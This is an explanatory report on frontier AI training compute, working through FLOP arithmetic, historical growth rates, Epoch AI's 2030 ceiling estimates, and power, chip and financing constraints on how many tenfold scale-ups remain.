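# How many more tenfold increases in AI training compute are possible, and what the limit means for cumulative risk

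## Training compute and how scale-ups are counted

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. A model such as those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, chips repeatedly run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the parameters slightly. Developers have found that more compute usually produces a more capable model, and since about 2010 they have increased the compute used for their largest models by a factor of four or five every year. Chips, electricity, money, data and time are limited, so growth at that pace has to end somewhere. Where it ends matters to anyone who forecasts AI, especially people who think each large increase carries some chance of catastrophe, because the total risk then depends partly on how many increases remain.

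Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Training totals are so large that researchers write 2e25 for a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Older work often uses petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.1e23 FLOP.

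An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The number of orders of magnitude between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a factor of 400 is 2.6 orders of magnitude. A "scale-up" here means one tenfold increase in the training compute of the largest model.

### What a training run adds up to

Four quantities fix the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

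The third factor, usually called utilization, is needed because chips never run at full speed for months. They sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, and they stop when something breaks.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good worked example. OpenAI has kept the model's design closed, as Patel and Wong (2023) pointed out in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, so outsiders have pieced the inputs together. A table reprinted in *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 95 days. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The calculation is as follows.

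- 25,000 chips × 3.12e14 FLOP/s = 7.8e18 FLOP/s for the whole cluster at peak.
- 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2 million seconds.
- 7.8e18 × 8.2 million = 6.4e25 FLOP, had no chip ever idled.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most complete public database of training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP. Dividing that by the peak of 6.4e25 FLOP shows that the estimate requires a utilization of about 33%, which is unremarkable. BLOOM, an open model whose developers did publish their numbers, reached 48% on the same type of chip. The calculation doesn't independently confirm Epoch's estimate.

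The table that gives the 25,000-chip figure is second-hand, and its row for GPT-5 is hard to believe. That row lists 144 million hours on Nvidia's newer H100 chips, which would come to roughly 1.7e26 FLOP at a third of peak. But Epoch AI holds that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is listed at 6.4e25 FLOP in Epoch's database. The GPT-4 row is more credible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also gives 90 to 100 days for the run, though both figures may come from the same unofficial reports.

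Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data. For language models of the usual design, it is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Both methods can be applied to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, which provides about as good a check as the field offers. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 FLOP from the model's size and training data. It also reports that training used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, that would be about 1e26 FLOP, so the two methods agree if utilization was 38%.

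Utilization is the least certain of the four factors, partly because people measure it in different ways. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the main training of an Italian model took about 235,000 of a total 250,000 A100-hours and ran at roughly 8% of peak. The main training therefore used 2.1e22 FLOP. The paper's total is 5.7e22 FLOP, more than twice as much, and the remaining 15,000 hours couldn't account for the difference even at peak. The developers presumably used a more generous measure of utilization to calculate the total.

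When a developer discloses neither hardware nor data, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran up to a factor of 5. Measured in tenfold steps, the typical error is about a third of a step, and the error at the top of the interval is about two-thirds.

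"Training compute" here means compute for the final training run only, as in Epoch AI's work. It excludes experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts compute for the whole development effort at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Every FLOP counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can roughly double the FLOP count with the same chips.

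### From a growth rate to months per scale-up

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes 12 / log₁₀(g) months. That is about 17 months at 5x a year and 20 months at 4x. Over five years, the difference adds up to about half a scale-up, with three and a half at 5x and three at 4x.

The growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's main study, with data to May 2024, fitted separate rates for several groups of models. Epoch's summary of its findings, as of September 2026, gives a later figure for language models. The last column below applies the formula to each central estimate.

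| Models | Growth per year (90% interval) | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 20 |
| Ten largest at any time, 2010–2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 17 |
| Ten largest at any time, after 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 19 |
| Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 17 |
| Frontier language models since 2020, later estimate | 5x (4–6) | 17 |

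Epoch AI recommends "4–5x a year" as the summary, and its other figures fall within that range: 4.4x in *Data on AI Models*, 4.6x in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and 4.8x in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they all come from one institute and largely from one database. The estimated rate also depends on which systems are included. The post-2018 rate of 4.2x leaves out two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x, or 23 months per scale-up.

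The study tests growth rates against known outcomes. Starting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x a year would give a largest model of 1e25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4e25 by December 2023, while growth of 5x a year would give 3e25 and 8e25. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2e25 FLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used about 5e25, so both fell between the two predictions. A forecast based only on data from before GPT-3 would have been much vaguer, because the growth rates available then ranged from about 3x to 7x a year.

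Past growth can be broken down using the same identity. Epoch AI fitted trends to each factor since 2018 and found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Utilization grew perhaps 1.1x a year, based on data from only 22 models. Total compute in the same study grew 4.17x a year, which is a scale-up every 19 months. Over 19 months, developers used about 2.3 times as many chips, each 1.7 times as fast, for twice as long. (These multiply to eight rather than ten because the records for each factor cover different sets of models.) Each of the three factors has its own obstacles, and if one is limited, the others must grow faster to keep the same pace.

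### The record in tenfold steps

Accounts of compute growth in modern AI usually start with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Lohn and Musser estimate that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute. If that model is GPT-3, as their discussion suggests, AlexNet took about 5e17 FLOP. The table places some landmark models on that scale, using Epoch AI's estimates for the rest. It isn't a full list of record holders.

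| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Tenfold steps above AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2012 | about 5e17 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 2e21 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3e23 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 2023 | 5e25 | 8.0 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5e26 | 9.0 |

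Nine tenfold increases in thirteen years is about one every 17 months, but the pace was uneven. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute of the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months since AlexNet, which is a tenfold increase in under a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this trend continued, a single training run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States by 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

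They were right about that trend. GPT-3 already used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied, and continuing the trend would have required a training run of about 9e25 FLOP by the end of 2021, more than GPT-4 used in 2023. Growth continued at a lower rate, but training compute for the largest models still rose more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's data show the slowdown starting around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early developers had been using small clusters and could expand cheaply, but runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

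Grok 4 was the largest training run with a published compute estimate in September 2025, and Epoch AI's summary still listed it as the largest a year later. None of the newer items under Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a larger one. The only estimates found for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, were informal guesses. If the trend of 4x to 5x a year had continued from Grok 4, the largest run by autumn 2026 would be around 3e27 or 4e27 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can say whether such a run has taken place.

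Enough hardware existed to cover part of that distance. Lee calculated that in December 2025 one Microsoft data center, Fairwater Atlanta, could have completed about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took. A single run using all that capacity for the same time would reach about 1.5e27 FLOP, half a tenfold step beyond Grok 4. But the capacity is weak evidence that such a run took place. GPT-5 shows that a company's newest model need not be its largest, and a developer may well prefer many experiments to one enormous run. The lack of disclosures since 2025 is therefore compatible with either continued, undisclosed growth or a real pause at the frontier.

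### Why count in steps at all

It is useful to count scale-ups in factors of ten because capability has tended to follow the logarithm of compute. Equal multiples of compute have brought roughly equal gains, so going from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP improves capability about as much as going from 1e24 to 1e25 did, but takes ten times as much additional compute. Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. It estimates that training runs of 2e29 FLOP could be feasible by 2030, which would put the largest model four tenfold steps above GPT-4, the same distance as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act also uses a power of ten, 1e25 FLOP, as its threshold for identifying models that may pose "systemic risks".

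Training compute is a poor way to rank two models from the same year, but a much better guide to differences in capability between models several tenfold increases apart. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked improvements in training methods that rival companies had made. People who attach risk to scale-ups are concerned with the differences across several increases. If a tenfold increase tends to bring abilities that earlier models lacked, it may also bring new dangers, and one can then ask what probability of catastrophe each further increase carries and how many increases remain.

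## What a ceiling means, and the estimate for 2030

How many tenfold increases remain depends on what stops them, and people use the word "ceiling" for three different limits. A dated ceiling is the largest training run that the available resources will allow by a given year. A growth limit restricts how fast compute can rise, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, but it doesn't set a maximum size. A physical limit is a maximum that no amount of money or time can raise.

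Confusing a ceiling for a particular year with a physical limit leads to wrong counts. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 2e29 FLOP for 2030, which is 2.6 tenfold increases above Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. Someone who mistook this for a physical limit would count only 2.6 more scale-ups. But if compute only doubled every year after 2030, which is far slower than the past trend, the largest run would still grow about a thousandfold by 2040. That would add three scale-ups, for a total of 5.6. A cumulative risk based on the smaller count would leave out more than half of them.

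### How Epoch AI found the lowest limit

A training run needs all of its inputs at once, so the scarcest one limits its size. Epoch AI examined four constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as chips compute and pass on their results. For each, it projected what would be available in 2030 and calculated the largest run this would allow. For power and chips, it also estimated that one developer could obtain roughly 10% to 40% of the supply. The lowest of the four results is the ceiling, and the constraint that sets it is the binding constraint.

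Converting a resource to FLOP uses the same four factors as any estimate of training compute. For example, 16 million H100 chips running at their 8-bit peak of 2e15 FLOP/s, with 40% utilization, would perform 2e29 FLOP in six months. If one developer can obtain at most a fifth of the world's production, manufacturers would have to make closer to 100 million such chips, or fewer, faster ones.

The lowest figure is the right limit only for resources that a run needs together. A run spread over several data centers needs both electricity and fast links between the sites, so Epoch AI took the lower of those two limits. A developer could instead train on a single large campus, so Epoch AI then took the higher of the distributed and single-campus results.

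The 80% intervals were 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP for power, 1e29 to 5e30 for chips, 6e28 to 2e32 for data and 3e30 to 1e32 for latency. Power was therefore likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The headline figure of 2e29 FLOP is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

That figure is also almost exactly what the trend would reach by 2030. The largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year gives 2e29. So the study's main finding is that past growth could continue until 2030, not that it must stop then. The assumptions were also cautious. Epoch AI assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, and it left out all training data generated by AI models. It thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations, and to plan three to five years ahead, could get considerably more electricity.

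More electricity wouldn't raise the ceiling very far, though. The study's median projection for chips allows a run of 9e29 FLOP, 4.5 times the headline figure, so a developer with unlimited power would gain about two-thirds of a scale-up before chips became the limit.

### Why several uncertain limits give a lower ceiling

When each limit is uncertain, the lowest central estimate can overstate how large a training run is possible, because any one resource can turn out scarcer than expected and a single shortage is enough to hold back the run.

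Suppose that power will limit a run to 5e28, 2e29 or 8e29 FLOP with equal probability, and that chips independently have the same three possible limits. The median limit is 2e29 for both. Five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 5e28, so the run is more likely than not to be limited to 5e28. Only one combination allows 8e29. On a logarithmic scale, the average outcome is about a quarter of a scale-up below the shared median.

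A rough calculation with the published ranges gives a similar result. If we treat each of the four ranges as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, put the middle of the power range at 2e29 FLOP, and assume that the errors are independent, the chance that all four resources allow 2e29 FLOP is only about one in three. A run of about 1.1e29 FLOP has an even chance of being feasible, which is again roughly a quarter of a scale-up below 2e29. Epoch AI didn't publish this calculation, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

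Treating the limits as independent is also too pessimistic, because an investment boom would bring more power stations and more chip factories together. Epoch AI therefore assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in chip production in its model. If all the limits rose and fell together, the adjustment would be close to zero. A fair central figure probably lies between 1.1e29 and 2e29. The headline figure of 2e29 matches the middle of the power range, which suggests that Epoch AI made little or no allowance for cases where power is sufficient but chips or data fall short.

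### Counting the steps

Going from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 2025 to 2e29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase, or 2.6 tenfold scale-ups. This would take 3.7 years if training compute grows 5x a year and 4.3 years if it grows 4x a year, so either rate would reach 2e29 FLOP in 2029.

The number of tenfold increases left depends on where the count starts. There are four between GPT-4 and 2e29 FLOP, and Grok 4 accounted for 1.4 of them, leaving 2.6. Undisclosed runs may have reduced that further, and if they have kept to the trend, only 1.7 or 1.8 are left.

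The hardware for the next tenfold increase already exists. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the largest known data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 40% of 16-bit peak speed, the whole data center would perform about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, about ten times the compute used to train Grok 4.

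### What Epoch AI has changed since 2024

The 2024 study estimated how large a training run could be. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, instead extends existing trends and looks for reasons they might break. It forecasts that training compute will probably keep growing at 4x to 5x a year, and that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP, or 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025.

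Those two figures are inconsistent if the count starts from Grok 4. A run of 1e29 FLOP would be 200 times as large as Grok 4's, while a thousandfold increase would reach 5e29 FLOP. The 1,000 is presumably five years of growth at 4x per year, rounded and applied to "today's" models in general. The table shows how much the choice of endpoint matters.

| Largest run in 2030 | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Scale-ups left | Years at 5x to 4x |
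|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 2024 power range | 2e28 | 40 | 1.6 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| *AI in 2030*, stated total | 1e29 | 200 | 2.3 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| 2024 headline | 2e29 | 400 | 2.6 | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| *AI in 2030*, stated multiple | 5e29 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.3 to 5.0 |
| High end of the 2024 power range | 2e30 | 4,000 | 3.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |

So 2.6 is a reasonable central count, with an uncertainty of about one scale-up either way from power alone.

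Epoch AI lists three kinds of events that could push compute off the trend. Investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly; chips or energy could run short; or the way people develop AI could change fundamentally. AI systems might take over much of the research, for instance, though this might well speed growth up. Epoch AI's most concrete warning is about energy. The largest runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, and on trend the largest run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power station can supply. Epoch AI accepts that anything beyond a few gigawatts may be unmanageable by then. It doesn't regard physics as an obstacle on this timescale, since, according to theoretical work, chips could still improve at least 50-fold.

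A footnote in the same work points to a limit on the growth of training compute. The world's installed AI computing capacity was growing by only 2.3x a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. Runs could grow faster than capacity because one frontier run occupied just 2.5% of it. If runs last equally long and grow at 4x a year, the largest one would occupy 40% of the world's capacity after five years. At 5x a year it would need 121%, which is impossible. Longer runs would need a smaller share, but once a single run takes up a large share of all AI chips, training compute can't grow much faster than the stock of chips. At 2.3x a year, a tenfold scale-up takes 33 months instead of 17 to 20.

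As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of scaling research included no newer edition of the ceiling study. According to the November dashboard, the main trends appear set to continue through 2030, but its figure of 5x a year for training compute is an average since 2020, so it is weak evidence about growth in 2026. Chip sales data are more current. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5x a year.

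### Whether developers will want such runs and pay for them

A feasible training run will happen only if someone buys the hardware. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost about $200 billion, or about half that if the run lasted six months instead of three. It explicitly excluded investment decisions from its analysis. A year later it called investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast.

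The case that developers will want such runs rests on the potential return. Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labor, and Epoch AI argues that capturing even a small part of that would justify investing trillions of dollars, provided that AI can replace a good deal of human work. The argument depends mostly on that condition. Even if it holds, a company might spend the money on experiments or inference (running finished models for customers) rather than on one giant run.

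Epoch AI replies that training and inference make each other more valuable. Its evidence suggests that developers can get the same quality with about ten times more training compute and ten times less inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then use 10 on each and get the same output with 20 units instead of 101. This is a good reason not to expect training to shrink to almost nothing, and available reports do show inference taking 60% to 80% of compute rather than nearly all of it. But the argument is about total training compute, which a company could spread over many medium-sized models.

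Evidence up to late 2026 mostly suggests that AI companies can pay for continued growth in training compute. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Chip performance per dollar has also been rising about 1.49x a year. If the companies benefit fully from that improvement, spending growth of 3x to 4x a year buys roughly 4.5x to 6x more computing each year, which is enough to sustain the past trend in training.

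Commentators disagree about how soon financing will limit AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading companies plan projects that cost far more than they earn in profit. The Information, introducing a panel on AI financing, described capital as the primary bottleneck. The panelists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing capacity and have to finance it themselves, so money may well look scarcer to them than to the large AI developers.

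Demand doesn't seem to be the weak point at present. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic had too little capacity in the spring of 2026 and that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Such a shortage encourages companies to build more, but it also makes reserving chips for training expensive. Companies also often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and any excess reduces their margins.

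The most specific argument for a slowdown starts from that uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't fund a thousandfold increase at once, because a wrong guess would cost too much. They will fund roughly a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to show a return, and then decide about the next one. Each round takes longer than the one before. A company can rent a small cluster almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a very large data center takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait. With these delays, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would place around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

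The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the added delay could be only half as long as it estimates. Investors might also commit earlier if they found a way to predict returns before a product launch. But gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, according to the 2026 dashboard, and OpenAI's plans point to some slowing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025.

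Longer lead times slow the growth of a company's total compute before they slow the growth of its largest training run, because the company can give training a bigger share of its compute. So Epoch AI thought in 2025 that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years. If growth then fell to 2.5x a year, getting from Grok 4 to a run of 2e29 FLOP would take five to six years instead of about four, and that run would come in late 2030 or 2031. Reaching it would still take 2.6 tenfold increases.

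## Electric power

Of the four limits that Epoch AI estimated for 2030, power was the lowest. The largest run that a given supply allows follows from a variant of the formula for counting chips:

training compute = watts × operations per joule × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so multiplying the first two factors gives the cluster's peak speed in FLOP/s. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

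Suppose a developer has 10 GW, roughly what the largest training run of 2030 would need if the trend continues, and uses it to run H100 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including power for the servers around them.

- 10 GW ÷ 1,400 watts = 7.1 million chips.
- 7.1 million chips × 1e15 FLOP/s = 7.1e21 FLOP/s at peak, or about 7e11 operations per joule.
- At 35% of peak speed, the cluster performs 2.5e21 FLOP/s.
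- Over 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds, that comes to 2.6e28 FLOP.

Chips that did four times as many operations per joule would raise the total to 1e29 FLOP. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that to about 2e29, which is the main estimate of the ceiling for 2030.

### How solid the inputs are

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is right only if all 10 GW reaches the computers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI calculates that processors, networking and other server parts bring this to about 1.4 kilowatts, and that cooling and power distribution bring it to 1.7. If the grid delivers 10 GW to the whole site, the result falls from 2e29 to 1.7e29 FLOP.

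A utilization of 35% lies between the estimates for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The fourfold gain in efficiency is based on the trend from 2010 to 2024, when the chips that developers use for training improved by about 1.28x a year in operations per joule. That rate compounds to 4.4x over six years. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated the rate at 1.26x for a broad set of chips but 1.4x for the leading AI chips. At 1.4x a year, the gain by 2030 would be 7.5x.

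The computers in Colossus 2 can draw about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and have the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, its chips already do roughly 2.2 times as much computation per joule as H100s, so a fourfold efficiency gain by 2030 looks cautious. Developers who have already switched to 8-bit arithmetic cannot get the doubling from it again.

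Four months is a little longer than the runs behind GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that runs would get even longer, so its estimate of the power needed is lower. It started from the 27 MW that Llama 3.1's 16,000 chips needed. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times as large, but better chips reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer training by a factor of 3. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 GW. It would last about seven months, three times Llama's 72 days, and use nearly the same energy as a four-month run at 10 GW.

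The difficulty is getting enough power at the same time, in places where a developer can use it. The energy itself is plentiful and inexpensive. Drawing 10 GW for 120 days uses 29 terawatt-hours, or 0.7% of the electricity that the United States generated in 2023. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centers were paying, it would cost about $2.5 billion, compared with roughly $200 billion for the chips.

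### One site or several

Based mostly on deals and plans, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The low end corresponds to Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end corresponds to a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, thought sites for 1 GW existed but a site for 5 GW would be hard to find.

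Existing power stations couldn't easily supply more. At least 27 American plants exceed 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably commit much of their output to other customers. The most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. Northern Virginia, the largest US data center hub, had 5 GW of capacity spread over nearly 300 data centers. It was on course to reach about 10 GW by 2030, which Epoch AI took as a rough upper bound for any one locality.

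A developer can get around local power limits by training one model at several sites at once, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated 2 to 45 GW for such multi-site training, with a central figure of 8 GW.

1. American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030.
2. Ordinary data centers, which run websites and business software, would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI.
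3. The company with the largest share might hold 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The range is so wide because the second step subtracts one large number from another, so a modest error in the forecast for all data centers becomes a large error in the forecast for one training run. Epoch AI considered total growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. At 10%, with everything else unchanged, only about 12 GW would be left for AI, and the largest run would get 3 GW. At 20%, the largest run would get 16 GW.

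The forecast for AI power capacity has already risen. In 2025 Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW in the United States plausible by 2030. If the largest training run could still use 26% of that capacity, it would have 13 GW instead of 8 GW.

### How much power the trend requires

Those figures are for supply. The best-known forecast of demand comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. It projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. To estimate how fast power demand will grow, it divides the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and run length. If compute grows 4.5x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.15x, power has to grow 2.8x a year.

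In the past, power for the largest runs grew only about 2.2x a year because run length was growing faster, by 26% to 50% annually. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow to 10% to 20%, since developers don't want to wait much longer for a finished model. If power then grows 2.8x a year, each tenfold increase in compute would take almost five times as much power as the one before it, up from a little over three times at past rates.

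Epoch AI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply 4 to 16 GW, and it was least sure about the upper end. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that compute per model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit in energy production. Because the report summarizes earlier analyses of the same constraints, its conclusion shows that a broad group of experts found those analyses credible, but it isn't independent evidence. The report also lists whether energy production can keep pace with AI among the gaps in current knowledge.

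### The sites that exist

By November 2026, one campus had reached the low end of the 2024 estimate for a single campus. According to Epoch AI, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle could supply its computers with about 1,037 MW, more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Cooling adds 20% to 40% to the power such sites need. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

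Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4x a year, the same rate as for leading AI chips. Training compute has grown faster than computing capacity, at 4x to 5x a year. To stay on that trend, developers have to train for longer, give one run a larger share of a site, use lower numerical precision or combine sites.

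The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a four-month run using the whole site at 35% of peak speed would total 1.3e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.6e28 in 8-bit. Extending the trend from Grok 4 gives 3e28 to 6e28 FLOP by then. Somewhat better chips could close most of that gap, so a single site would have enough power to keep the largest run close to the trend for about another year and a half.

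Reaching 2,263 MW in 2028 would also mean that the record had taken about a year and a half to double, rather than ten months. The 2028 figure may be too low, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. Companies have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger one could still open before the end of 2028.

### What slows supply

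Developers can build a gas or solar plant in less than two years, but new plants in the United States recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Developers had applied to connect 1,480 GW of new plants, more than the country's installed capacity of about 1,200 GW. Most applicants eventually withdraw, so this total greatly overstates how much new power is coming.

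The grid grows even more slowly. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. The effect varies by region. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, areas with little spare transmission may be unable to serve very large data centers by the dates AI companies are planning for.

Neighboring customers can object as well. When Amazon sought the full 960 MW from the nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit the company to the 300 MW it was already buying. They argued that a data center connected directly to a power station avoids paying its share of grid costs.

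A company that builds its own gas plant avoids the connection queue but needs turbines, and Latitude Media reports a backlog of orders for them. Only three manufacturers make the turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Google has been paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Gas plants also need pipelines and air pollution permits, and the rules differ by state. For its data centers in Memphis, xAI ended up building a power plant across the state line.

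### Does power bind first?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, regards electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes this as a premise and focuses on "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a planned data center can get electricity.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, takes the opposite view in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He thinks the United States can expand its power supply enough for AI, and that chipmaking machines will be the main constraint by 2030.

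Patel argues that companies that can't get combined-cycle turbines can buy converted aircraft engines, diesel-type engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centers. He expects about half of the capacity added toward the end of the decade to be "behind the meter", meaning it supplies a data center directly rather than through the grid.

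These alternatives are less efficient and more expensive, but Patel argues that this hardly matters because power is a small part of the cost of computing. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he would accept up to $3,500. For an H100 that needs 1.7 kilowatts, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,400, or about 8 cents an hour over five years. Patel puts the total cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, so the increase is about 6%.

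Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about cost in 2024. It estimated that having to pay for all the gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to what a developer spends on chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computing is falling faster than its power consumption, so each dollar's worth of chips needs more electricity. The added expense is noticeable but would not stop a company prepared to spend $200 billion on chips.

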